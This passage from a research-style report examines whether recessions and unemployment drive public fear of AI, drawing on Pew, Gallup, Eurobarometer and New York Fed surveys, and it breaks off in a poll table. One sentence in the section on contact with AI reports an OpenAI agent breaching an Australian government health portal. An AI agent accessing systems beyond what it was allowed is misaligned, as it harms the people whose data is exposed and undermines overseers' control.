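The rest of the record fits much less well. Coverage kept growing as unemployment fell to about 5% by 2016. The recession of 1990–91 came during a decline in coverage that lasted from 1987, when progress in AI disappointed investors and researchers, until 1995. Fast and Horvitz don't know what caused the rise in 2009, but they note that it followed advances in neural networks, the technique behind most modern AI. It also followed a front-page story about a meeting where scientists discussed the risks of AI.

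Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the 30 years of the study. However, the share of AI articles that worried about jobs rose sharply in the last few years, while the American labour market was improving. The share that expressed fear of losing control of AI also more than tripled from its level in the 1980s.

The figures for particular worries are rough. Fast and Horvitz counted a worry if at least one of the three readers noticed it. They checked the paragraphs labelled as being about military uses of AI and found that about a fifth of the labels were wrong. For the years before 1986, they had only article summaries. The first summary to mention AI's effect on jobs dates from the early 1980s, when unemployment was high, but only 40 summaries from 1956–1986 mentioned AI.

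### Countries with more unemployment were not consistently more afraid

Comparisons between European countries have produced conflicting results, even when researchers used the same surveys. In *Fear of robots at work*, Dekker, Salomons and van der Waal (2017) used the 2012 Eurobarometer to study 11,206 members of the labour force in 20 countries. They found that people in countries with poor economic conditions were more afraid of robots at work, though only "to some extent". Fear was also somewhat greater in countries that gave employees less protection from market forces.

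Gnambs and Appel expected a similar result but found a slight tendency in the opposite direction. Where unemployment was five percentage points higher, people's general view of robots was about 0.11 standard deviations more favourable, after adjustment for other differences between countries and respondents.

The two studies measured different things. Gnambs and Appel compared unemployment only with people's general view of robots, and a person can approve of robots that search collapsed buildings but still not want one at work. They also included pensioners and students, who are less exposed to a bad job market.

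Gnambs and Appel's adjustment for geography may matter even more. They adjusted for how far north each country lies, so in effect they compared countries at similar latitudes. Unemployment was highest in southern Europe, staying above 20% in Greece and Spain for much of the period, and southern Europeans also tended to have less favourable views of robots. If scarce jobs were the reason for those views, the adjustment would hide much of the effect of unemployment. But if the reason was something else, such as the kinds of industry southerners worked in, unemployment would wrongly appear to be the cause without the adjustment.

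Regional differences in attitudes to AI don't match economic hardship either. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), which covers 32 countries, finds that people in Asia and Latin America are on average more excited about AI products, while people in Europe and North America are more likely to be nervous. Asia and the West already differed before chatbots became popular. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2019 world poll in which people in Asia had more favourable expectations of AI than people in Western countries, even though American unemployment was below 4% for most of that year.

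But a rich country can be in recession while a poorer one is growing quickly. People in parts of Asia have seen their incomes rise for decades as new technology arrived, and may expect AI to continue the trend. Many people in Europe and North America have had slower income growth and may expect less from AI. If that explains the difference in attitudes, decades of growth affect attitudes more than the latest recession does.

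Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*, based on a 2025 survey in 30 countries, reports that excitement about AI "seems tied to economic outlooks". Confidence in the economy may make people welcome AI, or people may be confident about the economy because they expect AI to improve it.

Differences in sampling probably account for part of the gap between regions. In their survey of eight countries, Kelley and colleagues warn that online panels represent the general population less well where fewer people have access to technology, and include too many city dwellers in developing countries. They add that panel members in India are especially prone to giving socially desirable answers. Online polls may therefore overstate enthusiasm for AI in poorer countries.

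### Why comparing countries can't show what a downturn does

*Fear of Robots among European Workers* (Schut, 2025), a master's thesis, concludes that economic downturns amplify workers' fear of automation, particularly in cultures that are uncomfortable with uncertainty. Its data come from a single Eurobarometer survey in 2017, so they can show that workers were more afraid in countries with slower growth or higher unemployment, but not that workers in any country became more afraid when its economy got worse.

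A difference in fear between countries with different unemployment rates doesn't by itself show how fear would change in a recession. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of people fear robots in a country with 15% unemployment, and 40% do in a country with 5% unemployment. Fear is two points higher for each extra point of unemployment. But if a recession then doubled unemployment in the second country to 10%, fear there might stay at 40%, because the first country might have had more fear for other reasons, such as less schooling or more routine work.

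European surveys found that in 2017 Danes and Swedes viewed robots much more favourably than the average European did, while Greeks, who had far more unemployment, viewed them much less favourably. This comparison suggests that unemployment makes people dislike robots, but across the EU as a whole, views had worsened over the previous five years while unemployment fell.

Differences between countries are also fairly small compared with differences between people in the same country. Gnambs and Appel found that the country people lived in accounted for only about 5% of the variation in their general view of robots. Even if unemployment explained every difference between countries, most of the variation would remain unexplained.

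It would be more useful to ask the same question in many countries through several recessions and check whether fear rose most where unemployment rose most. Researchers could run a basic version of this test with the Eurobarometer series, but it has only three dates, and neither Gnambs and Appel nor Dekker and colleagues set out to compare changes in fear with changes in unemployment country by country.

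### People who have been unemployed fear more for their own jobs

For *The End of Work Feels Near* (2024), Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg surveyed 5,147 Americans and Germans in early 2019. Respondents were aged 18 to 55 and either working or looking for work. More than half expected digital technology to increase unemployment in their country. Just over a quarter were at least somewhat concerned that it would make them unemployed within five years.

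The correlation between these two worries was below 0.1, so people who expected mass unemployment were hardly more likely than others to fear for their own jobs.

In both countries, people who were or had been unemployed were more worried about losing their own jobs to automation, even after Arntz and colleagues adjusted for differences in education, income and type of work. People's jobs and work histories had little connection with their expectations for the country. In the United States, those expectations depended more on politics, and people on the left were more worried about national unemployment than people on the right.

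Past unemployment may well cause some of this fear, because someone who has been through a long job search has good reason to dread another. Some previously unemployed people may also have lost a job to a machine. Or they may differ from other workers in ways the survey didn't measure, such as poor health, that make any job loss more threatening.

A recession could therefore make some people much more afraid without changing national polls very much. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an extra 5% of workers lose their jobs, and that the share of these people who fear being replaced by machines rises from 25% to 45%. The share of all workers with this fear would rise by only one percentage point, which an ordinary poll of 1,000 people couldn't detect. The increase would be larger if those who kept their jobs also felt less secure, but it might still not show up in a poll that asked about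 jobs in general rather than the respondent's own.

Unemployed people are not unusually hostile to robots in general. Robohub's *Study shows public perception of robotics generally positive in EU but declining*, a summary of the 2014 Eurobarometer, lists groups that were more negative about robots and less engaged with them, including people who kept house (42%), retired people (37%), the unemployed (35%) and manual workers (29%). Retired people have no job for a robot to take, so unfamiliarity with robots may explain these attitudes better than fear of unemployment does.

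The Latin American survey asked people about the future of both their family's finances and their country's economy, which allows a direct comparison between personal and national economic worries. Cremaschi and colleagues used a statistic called mutual information to measure how closely each answer was connected with fear of machines. This statistic is zero if knowing one answer doesn't help in guessing the other.

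People's outlook for the national economy was slightly more closely related to fear than their personal outlook was in 2017, 2020 and 2023, and slightly less closely related in 2018. But no value was higher than 0.004, so neither outlook helped much in predicting who was afraid. In fuller statistical models, education and political views predicted fear more consistently than economic outlook did.

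Cremaschi and colleagues also sorted respondents into four groups, each made up of people with similar backgrounds and opinions. In 2020, 48% of the group most pessimistic about the economy expected robots to take their job, compared with 42% of the most optimistic group. By 2023 the gap had shrunk to three percentage points. In 2017, when the question was about jobs in general, the most optimistic group was slightly more worried than the most pessimistic one.

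The economic pessimists also trusted their government, courts and fellow citizens less than other respondents did. Some people may give gloomy answers to almost any question, which would link economic pessimism to fear of robots even if neither caused the other. Cremaschi and colleagues note that some research in richer countries has found a stronger link between the two, so the results from Latin America may not apply everywhere.

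### No experiment has tested the effect of economic news

A survey experiment could separate the effect of economic news from the effect of a gloomy temperament. Researchers would randomly assign people to receive different information about the economy, then ask everyone the same questions about machines. No published experiment seems to have done this.

Few researchers appear to have considered the question. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviews 251 studies of public attitudes to AI. It describes many influences on these attitudes, including age, education, national culture, trust in institutions and how easily people can understand an AI system's decisions, but not the state of the economy.

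The closest experiments change what people hear about machines. Arntz and colleagues told one randomly chosen group that new technology does not necessarily reduce employment, and described research by Graetz and Michaels finding that robots had not reduced total working hours. This lowered concern about national unemployment by 0.15 standard deviations compared with a group that received no information. The change came mainly from people who already expected technology to make human work less valuable. That a short text can change fear for jobs in general suggests that economic news might too. However, neither this experiment nor Mutz's experiments on the causes of job losses varied the overall state of the economy.

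Researchers could run the missing experiment without deceiving anyone, because professional forecasters often disagree. They could show one group a real forecast of rising unemployment and another a real forecast of steady unemployment. If bad economic news increases the fear that machines will take jobs, the first group should report more of that fear. Researchers could also ask about surveillance or driverless cars to find out whether bad economic news makes people more nervous about technology in general.

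An experiment that asks people to read a forecast might find no effect even if real recessions have one, because reading a forecast is very different from watching colleagues lose their jobs. Interviewing the same workers before and after a wave of layoffs would come closer to measuring a downturn's effect. Researchers could compare these workers with people who did the same job at firms that kept their staff, since both groups would have heard the same news about robots.

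## Does the state of the economy explain today's fear of AI?

The state of the economy explains little of Americans' general concern about AI. That concern jumped in 2023, when unemployment was close to its lowest level in fifty years, and has barely changed since, even though consumer sentiment has fallen a long way. Fear about AI's effect on jobs is harder to explain. It has kept growing, especially among young adults, who suffer most when employers stop hiring. But AI may be one reason employers are hiring so little, so it is difficult to separate the effect of the job market from that of the technology.

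### Concern jumped once, soon after ChatGPT appeared

The Pew Research Center has asked Americans six times whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. The table shows the share who were more concerned than excited alongside the unemployment rate from the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the University of Michigan's index of consumer sentiment, rounded to whole points.

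| Pew survey | More concerned than excited | Unemployment | Consumer sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 4.1% | 67 |
| December 2022 | 38% | 3.5% | 60 |
| August 2023 | 52% | 3.7% | 69 |
| August 2024 | 51% | 4.2% | 68 |
| June 2025 | 50% | 4.1% | 61 |
| June 2026 | 52% | 4.3% (May) | 50 |

Nearly all of the change came between December 2022 and August 2023, when the share rose by 14 points. OpenAI had released ChatGPT two weeks before the December survey, so most respondents had probably never used it. Over the next eight months, millions of people tried it and newspapers covered it heavily. Americans became more worried about AI in that time even though unemployment barely changed and consumer sentiment improved by about nine points.

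Pew worded the 2021 question differently, describing AI programs as designed to learn tasks that humans typically do, such as recognising speech or pictures. This could have affected the 2021 answers, but it can't explain the jump, because Pew used the same wording in 2022 and 2023.

Since August 2023, consumer sentiment has fallen by about 20 points, but the share of people who are more concerned than excited about AI has not changed. If pessimism about the economy made people more concerned about AI, that share should have grown. However, Pew's own question about the economy shows no such decline. Daniller, Cerda and colleagues (2026), in *Americans’ evaluations of the economy remain negative*, report that 19% of Americans rated the economy as excellent or good in April 2023 and 24% did in July 2026. By that measure, people were no more pessimistic in 2026, so there is no reason to expect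 concern about AI to have grown.

It's also possible that concern about AI would have faded in a better economy. West Germans became more accepting of computers at work as they got used to them, and Americans had more than three years to get used to chatbots by 2026. A weak economy might have kept their concern high without raising it further.

### Six surveys cannot support a correlation

The six surveys don't show whether a weak economy makes people fear AI, because the correlation between concern and unemployment changes too much when a single survey is left out. It is about 0.4 across all six, but rises to 0.7 without the 2021 survey and falls to about −0.1 without the 2022 survey.

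With only six observations, statisticians would not normally consider a correlation unlikely to be due to chance unless it was above about 0.8. Even that threshold assumes the surveys are independent, which they aren't, because most people who were worried about AI in 2024 were presumably still worried in 2025. The correlation between concern and consumer sentiment is about −0.1, so it is no more informative.

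More surveys from the same years would not help much either, because economic conditions varied too little. Between November 2021 and the spring of 2026, unemployment stayed between 3.4% and 4.5%. Pew found that 57% of Americans rated the economy as excellent or good in January 2020, just before the pandemic, but no more than 28% have done so in any of its surveys since September 2021. Pew has therefore asked about AI only when unemployment was low and public opinion of the economy was poor.

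### Fear for jobs has risen twice

Pew has asked about AI and jobs in the same words only twice. In August 2024, 64% of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the country over the next 20 years, and in June 2026, 71% did. Unemployment was almost the same on both dates. Seeing AI improve is also a much better reason to change a 20-year forecast than a bad year for job seekers, though people may not take the 20 years so literally.

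In a longer series, Gallup asks workers each August whether they worry that technology will make their own jobs obsolete in the near future. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that the share who worry rose seven points in a year, to 27%. The table shows the results for selected years alongside the August unemployment rate.

| August | Workers worried about becoming obsolete | Unemployment |
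|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 13% | 4.4% |
| 2021 | 15% | 5.1% |
| 2023 | 22% | 3.7% |
| 2025 | 20% | 4.3% |
| 2026 | 27% | 4.1% |

Workers' worry about AI rose sharply between 2021 and 2023 and again between 2025 and 2026, and unemployment fell both times. In 2021, when unemployment was highest, few workers were worried. These figures don't fit well with the idea that fear rises and falls with unemployment.

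The samples are small, so the size of each rise is uncertain. Gallup's 2023 figure came from 491 workers, according to The Columbian. If the 2025 and 2026 samples were similar in size, the real increase could have been anywhere from two to twelve points.

The 2023 rise came mostly from college graduates. The share of graduates who were worried rose from 8% in 2021 to 20% in 2023, according to HR Dive. Until then, workers without degrees had always been more anxious, as Marketplace (2023) noted. Graduates in particular became worried because they had just seen a program that could write reports and computer code. A change in the economy doesn't explain their worry, since they had a very good job market in 2023.

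The 2026 rise was broader. Bernama's *Lebih suku pekerja AS bimbang hilang pekerjaan akibat kemajuan teknologi* (2026) reports that worry increased among workers both with and without degrees. Gallup found that worry was much more common among workers aged 18 to 44 (34%) than among those 45 and over (19%). More workers worried about becoming obsolete than about being laid off (24%). This suggests that fear of technology is more than a general fear of unemployment.

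### Few layoffs and little hiring

The American labour market of 2026 is unusual because workers rarely lose their jobs but have trouble finding new ones. *Concern about finding a job is spiking* (Brown and Rothschild, 2026) reports that in early October new claims for unemployment benefits had been below 200,000 for a month, which has rarely happened since the 1960s. Officials at the Federal Reserve, the central bank, call the job market "low-hire, low-fire", according to *NY Fed survey finds Americans more worried over future jobless levels* (Derby, 2026).

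People's expectations match this description. Every month, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asks about 1,300 heads of household how likely they are to lose their job within a year and, if they did, how likely they would be to find another within three months. In December 2025, the average estimate of the chance of finding a new job fell to 43.1%, the lowest since the survey began, according to *Labor Market Expectations Deteriorate as Job Finding Expectations Reach Series Low* (2026). According to *Medium-Term Inflation Expectations Tick Down; Unemployment Expectations Deteriorate* (2026), it was 45.4% by August 2026, but people put their chance of losing their job at only 13.8%.

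Together, these two figures give a rough measure of how threatening unemployment looked. If the two chances are independent, the average worker saw a 7.5% chance of losing a job and still being out of work three months later (13.8% of 54.6%), down from 8.6% in December 2025. So this perceived risk had fallen by August, when Gallup found more workers worried about technology. Job-finding expectations that month were almost exactly at their average for the previous twelve months. Long job searches may help explain why fear is high, but they don't explain why it rose so much in that year.

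The jobs report for November 2026 can be read as good or bad news about the economy. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that employers cut 6,000 jobs, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. Unemployment still fell to 4.0%, because about 178,000 people left the labour force. One economist called the report "awesomely strong" because he thought nearly everyone who wanted a job had one. Hourly wages had risen by 3% in a year and prices by 3.7%, so the average worker could buy slightly less than a year earlier.

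The labour force shrank by about a million people over the year. If they had all stayed and been counted as unemployed, the unemployment rate would have been about 4.6% instead of 4.0%. Many probably retired or left the country, so the effect is smaller than that, but the fall in unemployment still makes the job market look healthier than it is.

White-collar workers have done worse than others. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies labour-market data, and RAISE US estimated in November 2026 that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if growth had continued at its pre-pandemic rate. According to Axios' *1m+ missing jobs*, white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The institute attributes the shortfall to reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and names AI as a possible cause.

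The fall of 700,000 is a count, but the 1.5 million figure assumes that hiring would not have slowed without AI. It might well have, because technology companies and other employers of office workers hired heavily in 2021 and 2022, when borrowing was cheap.

### A downturn for people looking for work

The United States had at most a mild downturn as measured by unemployment, which rose from 3.4% in April 2023 to 4.5% in November 2025 and then fell. An electrician or nurse with a steady job might not have noticed the downturn, but a 2025 graduate who had sent out two hundred applications for office jobs would have found the economy much harsher.

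The public has noticed how hard it is to find work. In July 2022, 27% of Americans told Pew they were very concerned about people who want to work being unable to find jobs. That share was 31% in January 2024 and reached 40% that September, as unemployment was rising. By early October 2026 it was 48%, the highest since Pew began asking.

Politics accounts for much of the increase, though. Between July 2022 and July 2026, the share rose from 28% to 57% among Democrats but only from 26% to 29% among Republicans. In September 2024, under a Democratic president, Republicans were slightly more concerned than Democrats. Democrats became the more concerned party after Donald Trump returned to office, so some respondents are probably expressing their opinions about the president.

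This partisan divide allows a rough test. If worry about scarce jobs were the main source of economic fear of AI, Democrats should be far more afraid than Republicans. In July 2026, Democrats were 28 points more likely than Republicans to be very concerned about job seekers, but only eight points more likely to be very concerned about AI's role in the economy (53% against 45%). The test isn't conclusive, because Republicans may have other reasons to worry about AI. But many people evidently fear what AI will do to the economy without thinking that jobs are hard to find now.

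### Adults under 30

Young adults are the best group in which to look for an effect of weak hiring on fear of AI. A low layoff rate does little to reassure someone who has no job yet, and people in their twenties change jobs more often than older workers do. The table shows results by age from *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026).

| Age | More concerned, 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 | Expect fewer jobs, 2024 | 2026 |
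|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 42% | 39% | 55% | 61% | 73% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 47% | 51% | 66% | 74% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 59% | 56% | 47% | 69% | 72% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 61% | 59% | 59% | 58% | 63% |

Between 2021 and 2023, concern about AI rose in every age group, most of all among people over 50. Many of them had retired or soon would, so the job market can't have been their main reason. After 2023, concern rose by another 13 points among adults under 30 but fell by 12 among people aged 50 to 64. These changes roughly cancelled out, so Pew's overall figure stayed flat.

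The second change is roughly what we would expect if weak hiring increased fear. It came after the job market had cooled, and it was largest in the age group that most needs employers to hire. The share of adults under 30 who expect AI to reduce jobs also rose by 12 points in two years, more than in any other group.

Among people aged 50 to 64, slightly more expected job losses from AI in 2026 than in 2024, but the share who were more concerned than excited about AI fell by nine points. They may have found AI useful, or at least less strange, while still expecting it to put people out of work. Many West Germans held the same two opinions about computers around 1990.

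But adults under 30 also have worries about AI that a full recovery in graduate hiring would not remove. McClain and Park note that this age group is the most likely to think AI will be bad for society and for themselves, and that these young adults largely expect it to make human connection and creativity harder to come by. Most use chatbots, and they are as likely to say these tools hurt their own creativity as to say they help it.

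Older people lost more confidence in the job market than younger people did, but their concern about AI rose less. When expectations of finding a job fell to a record low in December 2025, the New York Fed found the sharpest drop among people over 60 and those with no more than a high school education. Between June 2025 and June 2026, Pew found that concern about AI rose by eight points among adults under 30 and by three among people 65 and over. One month's drop is limited evidence, but it counts somewhat against the view that expecting a long job search drives fear of AI.

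### Is AI keeping young people out of work?

Young people may be afraid because AI has reduced their job prospects. The strongest evidence is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which used records from the payroll company ADP and sorted occupations by how much of the work AI could do. In the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations was stable or growing.

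The three economists also controlled for changes that affected each firm as a whole, because an ordinary slump would reduce a firm's hiring in every kind of job. If a bank hires fewer junior programmers but as many junior branch staff as before, a lack of customers is unlikely to be the reason.

The decline could still have a cause other than AI. Interest rates rose steeply in 2022, just before it began, and technology companies were recovering from their hiring boom. These companies may have cut back on junior programmers first, since experienced ones are harder to replace. Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026) also mentions remote work and employers' growing reluctance to train inexperienced staff as possible causes.

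In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed about 25,000 workers in Denmark in eleven occupations exposed to AI and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. They found that chatbots had no measurable effect on either, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%. But they surveyed people who already had jobs, so the study provides little evidence about graduates whom nobody hired. Their data also end in 2024, and AI systems have improved enormously since then.

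Unemployment among college graduates under 29 has also risen only slightly, from 3.1% before the pandemic to 3.7% since 2022, according to Axios. This average combines programmers with teachers and nurses, so it could hide a larger rise among programmers, and it counts graduates who took jobs in cafés as employed. Even so, the increase is much smaller than the rise in fear.

In an August 2026 poll by Axios and Generation Lab, about 27% of Americans aged 18 to 34 believed that they or someone they knew had lost a job to AI. According to Axios, research finds that such losses are far rarer than people think. But a fairly rare event can still affect someone in most people's circles. Suppose, for illustration, that everyone knows 100 others and one worker in 300 has lost a job to AI. About 28% of people would then know at least one of those workers. In the first eleven months of 2026, employers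 attributed to AI only about one job cut for every 1,150 employed Americans, so many of the 27% were probably blaming AI for a layoff that had another cause or that their employer had explained differently.

If AI did reduce junior hiring, some of the fear that seems to be caused by the economy is caused by AI. Suppose a graduate can't find work because accounting firms now give routine tasks to AI. A survey would record both her unemployment and her fear of AI, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that a weak economy had made her afraid.

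AI also strengthens other parts of the economy. Manufacturing gained 13,000 jobs in November 2026, helped by massive investment in AI, and Rainey reports that construction employment grew too. An electrician who wires data centres may have had a good year because of AI, even as her daughter at college worries about it.

### Americans are gloomy, but not about everything

A more general explanation is that Americans were unhappy about many things in 2026, including AI. In *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged*, Kiley, Shepard and colleagues (2026) found that Americans were deeply dissatisfied with the state of the nation that autumn and increasingly negative about the economy and the conflict with Iran. In October, 49% of Americans described the economy as poor, the most since 2022 (YouGov, *Nearly half of Americans describe the economy as poor*, 2026).

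Most of this economic gloom was about prices. Joanne Hsu, who directs the Michigan survey, attributed an improvement in sentiment in early June to cheaper gasoline (*Preliminary Results for June 2026*). In its November statement, reproduced by Advisor Perspectives, the university still blamed the cost of living for low sentiment. High prices give people no obvious reason to fear AI, so the collapse in sentiment between 2024 and 2026 is a weaker test of whether downturns increase fear than it first appears.

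People also kept their worries fairly separate. Daniller and colleagues found that the share of Americans who were very concerned about the price of gasoline rose from 34% to 56% between January and July 2026, while concern about job seekers and the stock market hardly changed. If one worry readily spread to others, such a large rise in concern about gasoline should have raised those concerns too.

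*Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the first Axios-CivicScience index of attitudes to AI, based on an online poll of more than 7,300 adults in October. Positive answers outnumbered negative ones by 10 percentage points on whether AI will speed up economic growth, but negative answers led by about 30 points on whether it will create more jobs. The overall index was 41.8 on a scale from 0 to 100, which is moderately negative.

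In a month when nearly half the country called the economy poor, more people than not thought AI would help it grow, though they were pessimistic about who would benefit. Generally gloomy people would probably have doubted the growth too. This is the first edition of the index, so it can't show whether these opinions have changed with the economy.

Many fears of AI don't concern work. Chapman University in California asks Americans every year how much they fear each of a long list of things. In the spring 2026 survey, AI harming the political process ranked third, behind corrupt officials and another world war, and AI hurting the economy ranked seventh. AI replacing people at work ranked lower but still in the top 25, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026). A shortage of jobs might explain some of the worry about the economy, but it is hard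 to see how it would make people fear for the political process.

### Contact with AI, reported incidents and headlines

Workers who use AI more often, or whose employers have adopted it, are more afraid of losing their jobs. In *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*, Makridis used four waves of Gallup's workforce surveys from 2023 to early 2026 and found that workers who used AI at least several times a week were more than twice as likely to fear that their jobs would disappear within five years as those who used it a few times a month or year. In early 2026, 18% of all employees thought this was likely, compared with 23% of those whose employers had adopted AI, according to SAN's *Half of Americans are using AI at work*.

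These workers all lived in the same national economy, so its condition can't explain the difference between them. Their occupations might, because a copywriter has more use for AI and more to fear from it than a roofer does. Makridis also found that using AI did not raise anxiety among employees with well-organised managers, which suggests that anxiety depends partly on what people expect their employer to do with AI, as well as on what AI can do.

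Chapman's survey found that people who use AI a lot worry about it less, which seems to contradict this, but the survey covered many kinds of harm. People who use a chatbot all day may stop believing that it will destroy democracy and become more convinced that it could do their jobs.

AI's growing ability matches the pattern of job fear reasonably well. Graduates became worried when chatbots learned to write, and worry spread to other workers as the systems improved. AI's growing ability matches general concern less well, because Pew's figure stayed between 50% and 52% from August 2023 to June 2026 while AI improved continuously. One big surprise seems to have changed general opinion of AI more than three years of steady progress did.

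Reports of AI systems misbehaving mostly came too late to affect these surveys. For example, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health portal in June 2026, but the government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Pew and Gallup had finished their interviews by then. Such incidents also give people more reason to fear losing control of AI than losing a job.

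News coverage is the hardest explanation to test. Heavy coverage after ChatGPT's release may have caused the jump in 2023, but journalists covered the program because it was new and surprising, so coverage and capability increased together. Predictions of mass unemployment from well-known executives may frighten people who have never used AI. Job fear among Americans over 65 rose from 58% to 63%, which could be an example, since few of them have much experience of the current job market. They may also have picked up the fear from their grandchildren.

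### Fear of AI may be lowering confidence in the job market

Fear of AI could also affect how people see the economy. Brown and Rothschild suggest that fear that AI will take jobs may already be weakening Americans' confidence in the labour market, even if AI isn't taking many jobs yet.

In August 2026, people surveyed by the New York Fed put the chance that unemployment would be higher in a year at 44.4%, the most since April 2020, when the pandemic had closed much of the economy. The increase in August appeared across age, education and income groups, and in October people put the chance even higher. Yet the actual unemployment rate had been drifting down since the previous November. AI is a plausible reason for this pessimism, because it is widely publicised and experts expect it to replace workers.

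At least where jobs are concerned, fear of technology also rose before worry about finding work. Gallup found the first jump in fear that technology would make jobs obsolete in August 2023. Five months later, the share of Americans very concerned about job seekers was still about 30%.

However, respondents had good reasons besides AI to expect more unemployment. The country was in a conflict with Iran, inflation was well above the Federal Reserve's 2% target, and Derby reports that the central bank was likely to raise interest rates, which usually slows hiring.

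Low consumer sentiment is weaker evidence that AI has had an effect. The Michigan index was 50 in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT appeared, and 49.5 in June 2026. High prices were enough to push it that low in 2022 and may well have been enough in 2026.

Fear of AI would do more economic damage if it made people stop spending, as Shiller worries it might, but there was little sign of this in August 2026. Households expected to spend 5.2% more over the next year, slightly above their average forecast over the previous twelve months, though they also expected prices to rise by 3.6%. They put the chance of leaving their job voluntarily within a year at 19.5%, also above average. People who seriously expected a machine to replace them soon would be less likely to quit.

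## What can polls on AI tell policymakers if fear depends partly on the economy?

Polls on AI are a fairly good guide to what Americans want from their government now, but they don't reliably show how dangerous AI is. A better economy would probably make some people less afraid for their jobs. Most Americans would probably still want slower development and stricter safety rules, because the majorities who want them now are large and include many people with other reasons for concern.

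### The case for discounting today's fear

Forecasts that machines will cause mass unemployment have a poor record. Pessimists Archive, a project that collects past fears of new technology, lists warnings about automation from every decade since the 1920s. By 1955 President Dwight Eisenhower was complaining that such fears had "plagued people for 150 years and always proved groundless".

Mokyr and colleagues give examples of forecasts that failed badly. In 1935 the labour economist Ewan Clague expected employers to keep displacing workers faster than they could reabsorb them. Eight years later, American factories could not find enough workers. In *The End of Work* (1995), Jeremy Rifkin quoted a union leader who thought that within thirty years as little as 2% of the world's labour force could produce all the goods people wanted. In 2025, farming alone still employed about a quarter of the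 world's workers.

The three historians explain in their LSE post that forecasters often consider only better ways of making existing products, and overlook new kinds of products and the jobs that come with them.

If fear also grows when the economy is weak, politicians have another reason to wait. A law can take years to pass and come into force, and by then the public may have stopped worrying.

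This argument has several weaknesses. Pessimists Archive collects alarms, so it contains many that came to nothing. A collection of old reassurances about asbestos or leaded petrol would suggest the opposite. Some alarms faded only after governments acted or a war created jobs. An official who waited for the fear of the 1930s to pass would have waited through a decade of high unemployment.

The failed forecasts are also about jobs, so they have little bearing on whether people could lose control of an AI system or use one to attack others.

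### A belief can be true whatever prompted it

A recession could prompt people to worry about AI whether or not they are right to. Similarly, a storm might prompt a homeowner to worry about her roof, but she can only find out whether it has a hole by looking.

If people become more afraid of AI in a slump regardless of how safe it is, then a rise in fear during a slump is weak evidence that AI is dangerous, though it doesn't show that AI is safe either. To judge the danger, policymakers need tests of AI systems, records of incidents and data on hiring.

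Polls are better suited to finding out what people want. A preference can deserve attention even if a weak economy contributed to it, since people also vote during downturns. Policymakers need to know whether the preference will last.

### Some people in past waves never recovered

The forecasts of mass unemployment were mostly wrong, but many individual workers were right to be afraid. In 1907 New York's lamplighters went on strike and left most of Manhattan's 25,000 gaslights unlit. Frey recounts that their trade was almost 500 years old and that electric light would soon end it. When the Belgian town of Verviers announced its switch to electricity, lamplighters there smashed the new lamps.

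The losses in the Industrial Revolution were much larger. Output per worker in Britain grew by 46% between 1770 and 1840, but Frey writes that real wages stagnated or fell for people on lower incomes. Mokyr and colleagues note that factories quickly wiped out the handloom weavers and framework knitters after 1815. They call this transition largely "a one-generation affair", but by many estimates, wages took longer than an average working lifetime to catch up with productivity.

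In *The Technology Trap* (2019), Frey argues that rulers before the Industrial Revolution often blocked labour-saving machines because they feared unrest, which kept their countries poor. He warns that workers who gain nothing from new technology may again try to stop it. If he is right, a government that favours AI has good reason to take fear of job losses seriously, even if it expects most people to benefit eventually.

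Governments can now do more for people who lose out from new technology than they could in 1815. Mokyr and colleagues suggest supplementing some workers' incomes and providing more public goods. But these measures help only if governments adopt them in time.

### AI may not follow the earlier pattern

Early machines replaced strength and dexterity but couldn't reason, calculate, read or hear, so displaced weavers' children could become engineers or telegraph operators. In 2015 Mokyr and colleagues expected future machines to have these abilities to some extent, and found it "frighteningly plausible" that this time would be different. They still doubted that technology would cause permanent mass unemployment.

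AI systems can now read, write and reason well enough to do many office tasks, so the disagreement is mainly about who will do new kinds of work. Employment could recover as it did before if people remain better at most of the new jobs, but the earlier recoveries are a poor guide if AI can learn those jobs as quickly as people can.

Some jobs may survive because customers want a person to do them. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) asked Americans who should read their medical scans if an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human. Only 3% wanted to rely on AI alone, while 81% wanted both AI and a human. The poll also found that 80% would be unwilling to take a job with an AI program as their direct supervisor. But people don't always act on such preferences. Many shoppers who say they like cashiers use the self-service checkout when the queue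 is shorter.

### What Americans told pollsters in September 2026

Two national polls from late September 2026 cover the speed of AI development, regulation and danger. For one, the AP-NORC Center, run by the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) summarises the results, and *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) gives more detail. The other poll is Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which has the same title as the March release.

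| Source | Question | Main answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ortutay and Sanders | Is AI development "too fast", "about right" or "too slow"? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
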